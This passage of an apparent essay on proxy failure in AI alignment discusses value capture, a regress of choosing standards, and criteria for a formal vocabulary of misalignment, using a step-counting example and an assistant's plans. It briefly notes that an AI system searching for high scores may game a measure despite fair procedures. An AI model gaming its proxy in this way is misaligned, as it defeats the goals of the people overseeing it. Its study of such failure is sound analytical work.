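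The account needs some standard besides the behaviour it evaluates. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that taking a drug shows that an addict prefers to take it. If this is true by definition, addiction can't be a proxy failure. John and colleagues reply that their account requires only that people don't automatically equate what someone chooses with what is good for them. It works equally well whether the standard is biological fitness, well-being or some other goal, so it can describe failure without a unique V.

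### Value capture

People can also lose the goal they started with. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it value capture when people replace complex values with simplified metrics, such as health with a step count. He argues that this is bad because the metric distorts their values. Neth agrees that something goes wrong, but doesn't think distortion alone explains why it is bad. Every proxy leaves something out, and proxies can still help people make decisions when their values are too complicated to measure.

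Neth instead explains the harm by its results. Suppose a university department measures its success by the number of papers it publishes. At first this may improve its research, but eventually its members flood journals with variations of the same paper. Neth describes such cases with a condition called Minimal Balance. It holds if, in every best feasible state, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy drives all the omitted attributes to their minimum, so it can't reach a best state. Minimal Balance is weaker than Actual Balance, and it depends only on which states are best, so it doesn't require a ranking of all states.

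Nguyen and Neth therefore disagree more about why value capture is bad than about whether it is. The difference matters when someone comes to care only about the metric. Suppose Ana starts counting her steps to improve her health, and after a year she cares only about the count. She now walks on an injured ankle and is pleased with the total. Neth's model keeps the true utility function fixed, so this is a loss in the model only if her earlier concern for health still counts. Nguyen's complaint applies even before she injures herself, but it also relies on her earlier values, because the complaint is that the metric has distorted them.

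In his commentary on John and colleagues, the psychiatrist George Ainslie proposes a test that would give a different answer. On his view, a proxy has hijacked someone only if the resulting preference is temporary, and a goal is an objective that outlasts temporary preferences. If Ana stays devoted to her step count, it has become her goal and has not hijacked her. The test suits addicts who keep trying to quit, but it seems wrong for Ana because it would not count value capture as hijacking when the capture is most thorough.

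Value capture also weakens one of Neth's remedies, which is to stop optimising a proxy when things seem to be getting worse overall. People can often sense this even if they can't measure their values. But if Ana judges her life by her step count, she won't notice that anything is wrong.

### The regress of standards

Every definition that avoids V requires choosing something else, such as readings, criteria, a baseline or norms. Judging whether that choice is good requires a further standard, which someone must also choose.

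Steiner accepts a circle in which people's meta-preferences help select the model that interprets them. This rules out interpretations that undermine themselves, such as a model of Ana that implies she would reject it. But more than one interpretation can support itself. Suppose Ana says that the assistant should ignore her habits, yet she always turns down plans that conflict with them. A model based on what she says implies that her habits don't count, which supports relying on her words. If the model is based on her habits instead, it implies that they do count, which supports relying on them. The two models disagree about plan B, and the circle gives no reason to start with one rather than the other.

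People can also stop the regress by agreeing on a procedure, such as a vote, a negotiation or Armstrong's constructive process. This produces a definite verdict and makes it clear who is responsible for it. Some evidence suggests that a fair procedure also reduces gaming. Fernández-Dols describes an experiment in which participants could earn undeserved money by misreporting a coin flip. They did so when the instructions seemed arbitrarily imposed, but not when the instructions were clear and procedurally fair. But fairness may not restrain an AI system that searches for high scores. Agreement also doesn't make the result correct, and people who had no part in it can reasonably object.

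The remaining response is to report how the verdict changes with the choice. Ana's three readings can be used alone, in pairs or all together, which gives seven possible sets of criteria. The table shows how many of the seven sets give each verdict when the baseline is an ordinary evening.

| Plan | Unambiguously better | Contested | Unambiguously worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
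| C | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The verdicts on A and C are the same across all seven sets of readings, while those on B and D vary. The counts aren't probabilities, because the seven sets needn't be equally reasonable. They also depend on which readings someone chooses to include. If we add the reading on which Ana values novelty above everything, there are 15 sets, and plan C is worse than the baseline on 7, contested on 7 and better on 1.

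Reporting the variation shows the consequences of each choice, although it doesn't end the regress. It is the best of the three responses for deciding whether a system has failed. But it doesn't select an action, so a system that has to act also needs a procedure for choosing one. Meta-preferences are useful evidence for judging failure and for choosing actions, but they can't settle every case.

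### Requirements for a formal vocabulary

John and colleagues note that existing formal theories of proxy failure tend to be specific to one field, and that it is unclear what a model of the general mechanism would look like. The cases above suggest four requirements for such a model. The list is a synthesis of those cases, not any one author's proposal.

A formal vocabulary should distinguish failure, as with plan C, from mere disagreement, as with plan D. The dominance test does this, but hackability doesn't, because either kind of conflict makes a pair of functions hackable.

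A description of proxy failure should also express its degree. Neth defines two measures of how much true utility is lost by optimising a proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state the proxy selects. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the selected state. In the example with happiness and beauty, optimisation ends at a utility of 4.25, and the ideal loss is 2.39. The actual loss is 1.75 if the starting state is (3, 3). If the starting state is (2, 2), the actual loss is −0.25, which is a gain.

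With several readings, each loss is in that reading's own units, so losses can't be compared directly across readings. Ratios within a reading avoid this problem. On Marklund and colleagues' scale, for example, plan C loses at least 40 per cent of the baseline value on every reading. Calculating these ratios requires a value for a random evening on each reading.

Given a single V, the vocabulary should yield the usual verdict, because otherwise it would define something other than what researchers now call misalignment. If V is the only criterion, no outcome can be contested, and the baseline dominates an outcome exactly when the outcome scores lower than the baseline under V. The theorems that assume V would then remain valid as special cases.

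Each verdict should come with the standards it depends on. "Plan C is a failure" is incomplete, just as "the shop is to the left" is incomplete without a point of view. A full statement would include the readings, the baseline and, for the test of dominated options, the available plans. For Hanoi, the full statement would be that the bounty failed when judged by the officials' goal of fewer rats and compared with paying no bounty. Someone who disputes the verdict can then say whether they reject the facts, the goal or the comparison.
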